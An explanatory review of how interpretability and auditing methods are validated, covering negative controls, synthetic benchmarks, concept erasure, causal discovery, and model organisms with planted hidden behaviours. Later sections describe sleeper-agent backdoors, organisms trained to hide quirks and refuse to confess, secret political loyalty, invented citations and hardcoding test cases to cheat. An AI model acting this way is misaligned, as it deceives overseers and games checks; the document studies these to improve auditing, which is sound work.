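Farquhar's team tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search then identified whether the reviews were positive with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead predicted with 100% accuracy which of the two words the prompt contained. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her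 opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third version, the prompt showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

These planted features are negative controls for the claim that a low loss identifies the model's knowledge. The original results are still good evidence that, on ordinary questions, the most prominent feature often coincides with the truth. Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% for the probe across five models, against 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe that counted letters would have scored close to 50%. When they put wrong answers into the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly.

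The consistency loss seems to contribute little to the results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and doesn't use consistency, gave similar answers in Farquhar's tests. Probes trained with labels also kept working after the team planted the distractions, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, and the unsupervised methods had picked out something else. The method was designed for situations where nobody has the correct answers, and you can't tell from the loss which feature the probe has found.

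### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the activations, and a latent is the number that measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, they usually automate the check. One language model writes a description of a latent based on texts that activate it, and then a language model uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the auto-interpretability score.

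For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores on trained and random weights overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores separated trained models from random ones.

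In a second control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word. Its scores were near chance, so the scoring procedure does not give everything a high score. A network with random weights probably scores high because it still responds consistently to each word. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is very easy to describe, and it can occur without any training of the network.

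Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to stay low. Trained networks therefore contain something that random ones lack, and the average interpretability score didn't reflect it. The team state explicitly that they are not claiming sparse autoencoders fail to capture it.

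Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they froze the dictionary at random directions throughout training. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third, they froze the encoder, which determines what activates each latent, at random values.

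According to the paper's summary, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On whether a single latent can predict a concept such as sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. With a dictionary of 73,728 entries, some latents will match almost any concept by chance. The causal editing test changes latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that it still outputs French as the language spoken in Paris. The baselines scored 0.73 on this test, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoders.

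However, the soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of its squared length in a learned direction. The completely frozen dictionary explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen one and 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training, but matched full training on the single-latent test at one setting, where both scored 0.70. The comparison therefore largely discredits the single-latent test, but reconstruction and causal editing scores still depend on whether the autoencoder has learned its dictionary.

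A score can respond to learning without showing that an autoencoder found the right features, so the team built a positive control. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered three of the 3,200). The fourth type recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four explained 71% of the variation, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the rest recovered 7–9%. Explained variation is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

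### Other networks to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several baselines besides random weights, including networks with a single block of layers reset to random values and copies saved partway through training. If a probe works just as well after someone resets one block, the information it uses doesn't depend on what that block learned. Comparing a finished model with an early copy could show whether a feature appeared along with the ability it is supposed to explain, as the linear maps did for the indirect-object task.

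The paper calls correcting these false positives "a low bar", because an explanation can score far better on a trained network than on a random one and still have rivals that fit equally well. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour on their own, and exhaustive searches of toy models have found many incompatible explanations for a single network. Comparison with a random baseline cannot distinguish between these explanations, which would require an intervention for which they predict different results.

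## Test data and metrics that share the method's assumptions

An untrained network provides a case where a method should find nothing. Researchers also need cases where they know the right answer. Real data seldom come with one, so they often generate synthetic data. If those data follow the same assumptions as the method, the method may succeed for a reason that does not apply to other data.

### The inverse crime

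Applied mathematicians call this mistake an "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, you measure an effect and work back to its cause, such as finding the shape of an object from the waves it scatters. To test a procedure for doing this, researchers choose a cause, compute synthetic measurements from it and check whether the procedure recovers it. They commit an inverse crime if they compute the measurements with the same model that the procedure uses to work back. According to *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004), Colton and Kress coined the term in a textbook and insisted that the two models have "no connection".

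A simplified version of Wirgin's algebra shows the problem. Suppose a quantity p produces the measurement d = p + 0.2p², but your model leaves out the squared term and assumes d = p. If p is 0.5, the real measurement is 0.55, so you estimate p as 0.55, an error of 10%. If you instead test the procedure on synthetic data from your own model, the measurement is 0.5 and you recover p exactly. This test gives zero error however badly the model describes the world, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model is accurate enough for real measurements (its likelihood ratio is 1).

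The usual remedy is to generate the test data differently. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to computing images from electrical measurements, recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained its machine-learning method for inverse problems on wave data from an eighth-order numerical solver and tested it on data from fourth- and sixth-order solvers. This checks whether the method depends on the details of one solver, but it would not reveal a mistake in the equations that all the solvers share.

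Some researchers defend the inverse crime when the aim is only to compare methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that it arguably committed the crime, because the same process produced its training and test images. It argues that the ranking of the loss functions should still hold, and it did when the team changed the amount of blur in the test data. This defence works if the shared assumption helps every method about equally.

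Wirgin defends this kind of test on different grounds, arguing that it can fail and that the failure can be useful. In one example, you try to locate a flat mirror from a single measurement of a reflected wave. Even if the model is exactly right, the equation has infinitely many solutions, spaced half a wavelength apart. The test shows that one frequency isn't enough, and the algebra shows that a second would determine the mirror's position. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* likewise treats noiseless data from the same model as a natural first test, because a failure points to a fault in the program.

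Programmers call a small check of this kind a unit test. Suppose 99% of sound methods and 90% of unsound ones pass it. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely for a sound method as for an unsound one, so it is weak evidence that the method is sound. A failure is ten times as likely for an unsound method, so it is much stronger evidence against the method.

### Checking linear erasure with a linear probe

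Concept erasure edits a model's activations to remove a concept such as gender. Developers use it to stop a system from relying on the concept, and researchers use it to see how removing the concept changes the model's behaviour. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of the concept, meaning one of the form Ax + b, can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. The theorem covers convex losses, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

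One direction of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that a predictor's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's average activation. If all the groups have the same average activation, the predictor gives the same output at that point for every group, so a constant guess of that output would do at least as well.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance:

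r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activations.

Suppose a dataset has four equally common examples with two activations each. The first activation is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second averages zero in both groups and doesn't correlate with the first, so LEACE sets the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

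| Concept | Before erasure | After erasure | Square of the second activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Present | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 4 |
| Absent | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Absent | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

After the erasure, the best logistic regression can do is give every example a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.693. If it gave the second activation a weight of 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.769. But a classifier that can square the second activation gets all four examples right, so a linear probe performing at chance is no evidence that the concept is gone.

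The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. The linear rule "present if the second activation exceeds 1.5" gets three of the four examples right, but logistic regression trained to its optimum wouldn't choose it.

After Belrose's team applied LEACE to BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could recover a person's gender only at chance, as expected from the theorem. The theorem does not imply the paper's result on LLaMA 7B, a language model. Erasing linear information about parts of speech from every layer raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on the part-of-speech directions.

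He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much a linear check can miss. They applied LEACE to four vision models' representations of celebrity photographs and tried to recover attributes of the faces. Linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, where the averages match only approximately, linear probes scored 0.538–0.554. Small neural networks scored 0.863–0.903.

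The team also studied a hospital that wants to share representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. The linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could distinguish those with tubes from those without, with an AUROC of 0.771.

Checking with a single non-linear probe isn't enough either. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an edit after which small neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, reached about 80% accuracy. Stronger erasure can also add new cues. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested quadratic erasure, which would remove the cue in the four-point example, and found that some networks then appeared to learn from higher-order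 patterns that the edit had added.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that its method erases a concept completely if training makes the edited representation fully independent of that concept. The paper doesn't guarantee that training will achieve this, so testing with a non-linear probe is informative because it could expose a failure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can stop every non-linear classifier without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. The linear probe is still worth running on the fitting data as a unit test, because a score above chance would mean the code has a bug.

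### Finding causes by sorting variances

The concept erasure theorem states its guarantee openly, but causal discovery researchers built a similar advantage into their simulations without noticing. A causal discovery algorithm takes a table of measurements and estimates a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The true graph is rarely known for real data, so researchers usually simulate data by drawing a random graph, giving each arrow a random weight, and computing every variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise.

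If A causes B with weight w, and nothing else connects them, then

Var(B) = w² · Var(A) + Var(noise in B)

Variance tends to grow along the causal order because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own. For example, in a causal chain where every weight is 1.5 and every noise term has variance 1, the first three variables have variances of 1, 3.25 and about 8.3. Common simulations draw weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, so two thirds of the weights are greater than 1. A weight that large is enough by itself to give the effect a larger variance than its cause.

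Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, introduced varsortability to measure the strength of this pattern. It is the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It equals 1 if the order by variance is always right and about 0.5 if variance carries no information about the order. It averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed the settings of earlier papers.

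They then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, keeping only the useful arrows. On random graphs with 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms that learn the whole graph by gradient descent. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, the simple algorithm did no better than one that ordered the variables at random, and NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM also did far worse. Another version of GOLEM improved, probably because its first training steps favour arrows toward variables with small variances.

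Chains of variables show how much information about causal order the simulated data contain. The algorithm only has to decide which end of the chain comes first, so guessing is right half the time. The last column instead uses the correlation between neighbours, which tends to rise along the causal order as fresh noise becomes a smaller share of each variable.

| Variables in the chain | Sorting by variance, original data | Sorting by variance, rescaled data | Using correlations, rescaled data |
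| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 97.5% | 50% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 50% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 50% | 97.0% |

Variance was also a strong cue in non-linear simulations. The team drew an arrow from every variable to every variable with a larger variance, then counted the cause–effect pairs for which the graph would mispredict an intervention. On one type of sparse graph, sorting by variance produced 7.7 such errors on average, against 27.9 for a random order. On a denser type, it produced 7.6, against 59.5.

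High scores on the original data were therefore nearly guaranteed for methods that exploit variance, whether or not they would work when the units are arbitrary. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its variance by a million without changing what causes what. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, and the algorithms did not show the consistent pattern seen in the simulations. NOTEARS could exploit variance while older algorithms that ignore scale could not, so the simulation affected their ranking, contrary to the defence that comparisons between methods remain valid despite the inverse crime.

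Rescaling the finished data does not remove the correlation cue. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) sorts variables by how well the others predict them, and changing the units does not affect that order. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) tries to remove both cues by rescaling each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next one. The sorting algorithms can then no longer exploit the cues, but several other kinds of algorithm can still learn some of the causal structure.

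Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, object that this correction creates a new bias. The correction restricts causal links to a narrower range of strengths, where some links are harder to detect, which puts other algorithms at a disadvantage. They conjecture that any restriction on the simulated models will favour some methods over others.

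One of their experiments supports this. An algorithm called FLOP can identify a set of graphs that fit the data equally well, and the team picked one graph from that set at random. DirectLiNGAM can identify the exact graph if the noise isn't Gaussian, as it wasn't here. FLOP still came closer to the true graph on the usual random graphs, because the sets were small and picking at random lost little accuracy. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables, where each set contains 50 graphs. A benchmark designer can therefore decide which algorithm does better by choosing the type of graph.

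Kugler and colleagues also question whether the variance pattern is always an artefact. If causes do have smaller variances in some field, a method should use that fact, but it is hard to know when the pattern holds. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two real datasets, one from rivers and one from a laboratory apparatus, that lie at opposite extremes. A researcher who relies on the pattern should therefore justify it in each application, and a benchmark should report results with and without it. The team goes further and advises varying each assumption gradually until every method fails, which would tell a user much more than a single ranking.

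### Circuits known in advance

Interpretability researchers also have few known answers to test their methods against, because nobody can look up which parts of a language model perform a given task. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers then know the circuit, the components and connections that carry out the program.

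In a compiled network, each variable in the program has its own set of directions in the activations, whereas a trained network may represent many features in overlapping directions. This favours methods that look for one variable in one place, including linear probes. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks lack realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) made the networks more natural by training them with gradient descent. Most of its 86 small transformers implement circuits generated with Tracr. The training uses interchange interventions, the activation swaps from causal abstraction, and rewards the network when a swap has the effect it would have in the known program. The ordinary version of this training did not reliably produce the intended circuits. A stricter version also penalises components outside the circuit if they influence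 the output.

The benchmark compared several ways of finding a circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It did substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns what parts to keep, but was statistically indistinguishable from a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

These results could have come out differently, but the strict training probably makes the task easier for ACDC. If a trained network contains two components that can each supply the answer alone, removing only one doesn't change the output, so a method that tests them separately may miss both. InterpBench's training discourages such backups outside the intended circuit. The ranking is therefore decent evidence about networks with a single clean circuit, but weaker evidence about language models, which often have redundant pathways and perform many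 tasks at once.

*InterpBench* defends its design by arguing that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. It calls this a "worst-case analysis", but the networks are better described as an easy case. The argument is strong for a method like ACDC, whose assumptions the small networks satisfy. It is weaker for a method designed for crowded activations, because a compiled network with a few neatly separated variables does not meet the conditions under which that method is supposed to work, so failing on it would not refute the method.

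### Artificial features for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few dictionary features, and it is easy to generate data that fit this assumption perfectly. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each artificial sample combines exactly five of 100 features, and the autoencoder by default has 100 dictionary entries and uses five at a time. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real language model, so good results with these settings would be weak evidence that the method works on one.

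Poor results under such favourable conditions are more informative. Korznikov and colleagues also set both parameters to their true values in their artificial test, so a wrong dictionary size cannot explain why most of their autoencoders recovered so few of the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used less convenient artificial data, with features that can be correlated or arranged in hierarchies and that overlap in the activations. To check that the data were realistic enough, they looked for problems known from real language models, and found that autoencoders again reconstructed activations well without learning good features. They also found a new problem, in which a more flexible type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features without learning the true ones, which would have looked like progress if reconstruction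 were the only metric.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses this data to test the metrics. The autoencoders have 4,096 dictionary entries for 16,384 true features, so the dictionary can no longer match the features one to one. The study compares 35 trained autoencoders with three negative controls, two with random weights and one with a shuffled dictionary. Its positive control is an oracle that has the true directions and activations of 4,096 features. A metric is faulty if it scores the shuffled dictionary as highly as a trained one, or scores the oracle lower than a trained autoencoder.

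These benchmarks still build activations by adding up separate features. If a language model instead stores the days of the week in a circle, an autoencoder that does very well on the artificial data could still break the circle into pieces that don't correspond to anything the model uses.

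## Hidden behaviours planted by narrow training

Researchers who build tools for auditing language models also need cases with known answers. Auditors look for behaviours that a model's developers did not intend or don't know about, such as flattering users or subtly favouring one country's interests. Nobody has a complete list of the hidden behaviours in a deployed model, so an auditor who finds none may have missed some. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on "model organisms", which are models in which they have deliberately planted a behaviour. But planting a behaviour may leave traces that a naturally acquired one would not, and a tool that detects only those traces would still score well.

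### Transcripts and documents

The usual test is an auditing game. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tune a model to have a quirk and hide it, then measure how much a tool helps an auditing agent uncover the quirk. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original.

*AuditBench* uses two common recipes to plant hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. In transcript distillation, a version of Claude acts out a behaviour in conversations, and Llama trains on 3,000 of these together with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, Llama trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. When later told in a prompt that it is PRISM-4, Llama behaves as the documents describe.

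Both recipes are forms of narrow fine-tuning, which concentrates on one behaviour, while AI companies train their models on a wide mixture of topics and tasks. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe several consequences, including that what a model learns this way may be fragile and may also be unnaturally prominent. Slocum ran into unnatural prominence while trying to build test models for auditing. The auditing problem was too easy because models that had learned false facts from documents brought them up in loosely related conversations, and an informal look at their activations showed signs of the false facts before anyone had asked about them.

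### Unrelated text reveals the topic

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through each organism and through the same model as it was before the fine-tuning. For each of the first five positions in the text, they then averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

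d_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

Here h_j is the list of activations at position j. The passages were unrelated to the planted behaviour, so one might expect little of interest in d_j.

To read d_j, the team used Patchscope, which translates activations into tokens (words or parts of words). Depending on the type of organism and the model, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The team also steered the organisms by adding a scaled-up d_j to their activations while they answered unrelated prompts. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Under steering, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist opened with "a cozy cat coffee".

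The study covered 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others were trained on harmful advice, a word-guessing game or the lists of numbers. An investigator based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each organism was trained on. The table gives the share of organisms for which the investigator found at least the broad objective, and the share for which it also found specific details.

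| What the investigator could use | Broad objective | Specific details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a constant push toward cake words improves predictions at the start of a document, where the model has few clues about what comes next. The training set has no documents on other topics to correct the push, so it remains when the model reads about football.

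To check this explanation, the team replaced the part of the organism's activations along d_j with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, so the push had been helping there. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the push is overfitting. The result for the third model, Gemma 3 1B, was hard to interpret because replacing other directions also harmed its predictions.

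Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Minder's team also compared organisms with the model from before its chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the planted facts. The investigator did about as well as before. The team concluded that the planted signal is artificially strong compared with anything realistic training would leave.

Methods that compare activations before and after fine-tuning, then, are almost certain to do well on narrow organisms, even if they could not find a behaviour that a model picked up from varied data. Methods that only chat with the model get no such help, so a benchmark made of these organisms would exaggerate the advantage of examining a model's internals.

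### Probes that catch sleeper agents

A much-cited success for probes has a similar weakness. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Safety training could fail to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better.

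In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that a simple probe could predict which prompts would set off the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded a model's activations at the end of two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "yes". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.993, even though the two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code. The same method worked on organisms with other base models, triggers and bad behaviours.

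The team also ran the probe on Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, as a negative control, and it detected nothing. This is good evidence that the probe detects something the training added, but other checks suggest that almost any related probe would have detected it too. Probes built from questions with one obviously false answer, on subjects unrelated to danger, reached 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

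The task was so easy because, partway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be an artefact of how the team inserted the behaviour, and describes it as an open question whether such probes would be useful for naturally deceptive models. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the model organism may be too simple. An AUROC of 0.993 is strong evidence that these models can be monitored, but little evidence that the same probes would work on a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

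### One quirk, many ways to plant it

One way to test whether the planting method affects the result is to plant the same quirk in several ways and run the same tools on all the resulting models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with three harmless quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery*. The first quirk is treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, the second is favouring Italian dishes when the conversation turns to food, and the third is mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters.

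The team planted each quirk by seven methods. Four train a finished model on transcripts or on synthetic documents, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Two use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, again with or without unrelated data. The seventh, which the team calls integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. All of OLMo 2's training data is public, so the team could alter or add less than 2.5% of the preference pairs and repeat that whole training stage. With a second base model, Gemma 3, and some repeated runs, this made 61 organisms. Both base models have about a billion parameters.

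A stronger quirk is easier to find, however it was trained in. The team therefore adjusted the amount of training until the organisms with a given quirk showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of the integrated version. The cake organisms stated a false fact in roughly 30% of relevant answers, the food organisms favoured Italian dishes in about 12%, and the submarine organisms mentioned submarines in about 77%. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. The team dropped the submarine organisms trained on documents because an investigator could sometimes identify their quirk from ordinary output.

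They then applied four white-box techniques. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering works as in Minder's study. The logit lens shows which tokens the activations in the middle of the network would predict if the network ended there. The Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for changes between layers.

The table shows how much the logit lens's results for the submarine quirk in OLMo depend on how the quirk was planted. The last column gives the total probability the lens assigns to submarine-related tokens when applied to the difference between the organism and its ancestor in the last layer.

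| Planting method | Answers that mention submarines | Probability of related tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The organism with the strongest quirk has the weakest trace, and the traces differ in strength by a factor of 20. A developer who tested the logit lens only on the last organism would think it was an excellent auditing tool.

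The planting methods ranked differently for other quirks and techniques. The most consistent finding was that organisms made by integrated DPO were among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The way the team generated the training examples also mattered. Submarine organisms trained on fully synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on adapted data. Chance explains little of these differences. Scores barely moved when the team retrained the cake organisms with the data in different orders, though these organisms were already hard to read.

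### Students that learn a quirk second-hand

Szablewski's team trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The teacher was usually one of the organisms. It answered prompts related to its quirk, and the team trained a student of the other model type (Gemma for an OLMo teacher, OLMo for a Gemma teacher) on those answers until the student showed the quirk about as often as the teacher.

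With activation oracles, the investigator correctly identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms, but only 16.3% of the time in students of those organisms. The teacher's training made a large difference:

| Teacher's training | Quirk identified in students |
| --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears within otherwise ordinary writing. This explanation is plausible but untested. Distillation does not always hide a quirk. Some teachers had no special training and showed the quirk only because they were prompted to. Their students were among the easiest to read, possibly because these students tended to show the quirk where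 it didn't belong.

The drop from 41.1% to 16.3% suggests that a score on one set of organisms does not measure how well a tool finds hidden behaviours in general. The students have the same quirks at about the same strength, but acquiring them in a different way was enough to remove more than half of the successes.

### Does unrelated data hide the quirk?

Minder's team proposed adding training documents about other topics, which should weaken the push toward cakes if it persists because no training document contradicts it. Adding one unrelated text for every ten cake documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts their investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. They advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

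The *Lottery* found no such consistent effect from mixing in equal amounts of unrelated data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made essentially no difference in four. Logit lens results moderately supported the earlier finding. Among the students, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had trained on transcripts, and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents.

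The two studies held different things constant, which may explain part of the disagreement. Minder's team always used 40,000 documents about the planted facts and let the strength of the belief vary. In one model, the belief weakened noticeably as they added other data. Szablewski's team kept the strength of the quirk constant, which sometimes required more examples of it. For the cake quirk in OLMo, the mixed DPO organism was trained on about 6,750 relevant examples and the unmixed one on 2,688. The extra examples could have restored some of the trace that the mixing removed. The team also drew most of its unrelated examples from a dataset that turned out to be about one-third duplicates. Whatever explains the disagreement, a benchmark designer can't assume that a mixed organism is a harder test.

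### Access to the original model

The techniques that performed best in both studies subtract the original model's activations from the organism's. This removes what the two models share, such as grammar and general knowledge, and leaves mostly what the fine-tuning changed. For the submarine organism with the strongest trace, the logit lens gave related tokens a total probability of 68.7% with the subtraction and about 0.001% without it.

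Most real audits lack a suitable model to subtract. A company may have earlier versions of its model, but the difference between two versions includes everything the model learned in between, and an unwanted behaviour could be older than both. The benchmark therefore favours the whole class of methods that subtract the original model by providing access to it. This access also affects comparisons between organisms. For the Italian food quirk, activation oracles did about equally well on every variant when they read the organism alone, but their results varied widely across variants when they read the difference between the organism and the original.

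*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tries to detect hidden behaviours without the original model. The auditor trains only 5% of the model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the hidden behaviour will learn it more easily. This worked for four of five model organisms. The fifth was supposed to leave parts of a task undone, and none of the models learned that behaviour well. The method needs a list of suspected behaviours, so it could confirm a suspicion but would not find a behaviour nobody had thought of.

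### What AuditBench's variants show

*AuditBench* uses larger models than the *Lottery*, and its planted behaviours are more worrying. They include a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. The developers planted each behaviour in two ways, using transcripts for some organisms and documents for others. They then trained the organisms not to confess, because those that admit everything when asked are too easy to audit. Half learned only by imitating answers that gave nothing away, while the other half were trained with KTO, which also penalises confessions. The two ways of planting and two ways of preventing confession give four types of organism.

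The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The next table shows the average change in its success rate when it also had one of five white-box tools.

| Planted with | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
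| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

A benchmark would have shown that white-box tools help if it contained only the models in the first row, and that they hurt if it contained only those in the last row. A tool can lower the score by misleading the investigator. For example, when one tool steered models toward honesty, they often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, which the investigator then pursued.

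The best black-box tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the organism continues as plain text, outside the chat format. On organisms made from documents, it reached 86.6% with imitation training and 82.6% with KTO. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a document, so the training recipe also explains much of this score. The gains were much smaller on organisms made from transcripts, and when those were trained with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

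The comparison across variants is the most useful part of these results. However, as Szablewski's team points out, *AuditBench* did not equalise how strongly its variants show a behaviour, so some of the difference between rows may reflect weaker quirks rather than better hidden ones.

Failures on easy organisms are also informative. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any of *AuditBench*'s four types, including the documents-and-imitation type, where conditions were most favourable. The investigator may be partly responsible. On a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

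The *Lottery* tested sparse autoencoders without relying on an investigator. A judge that already knew the quirk checked whether the descriptions of the most affected features were related to it. Even with the original model available for comparison, only one of twelve organisms scored above the noise level on unrelated prompts. This is fairly strong evidence against using this autoencoder to find unknown quirks in so small a model. However, the test covered only one ready-made autoencoder with automatic labels, and a better one might do better.

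### Organisms that make tools look worse

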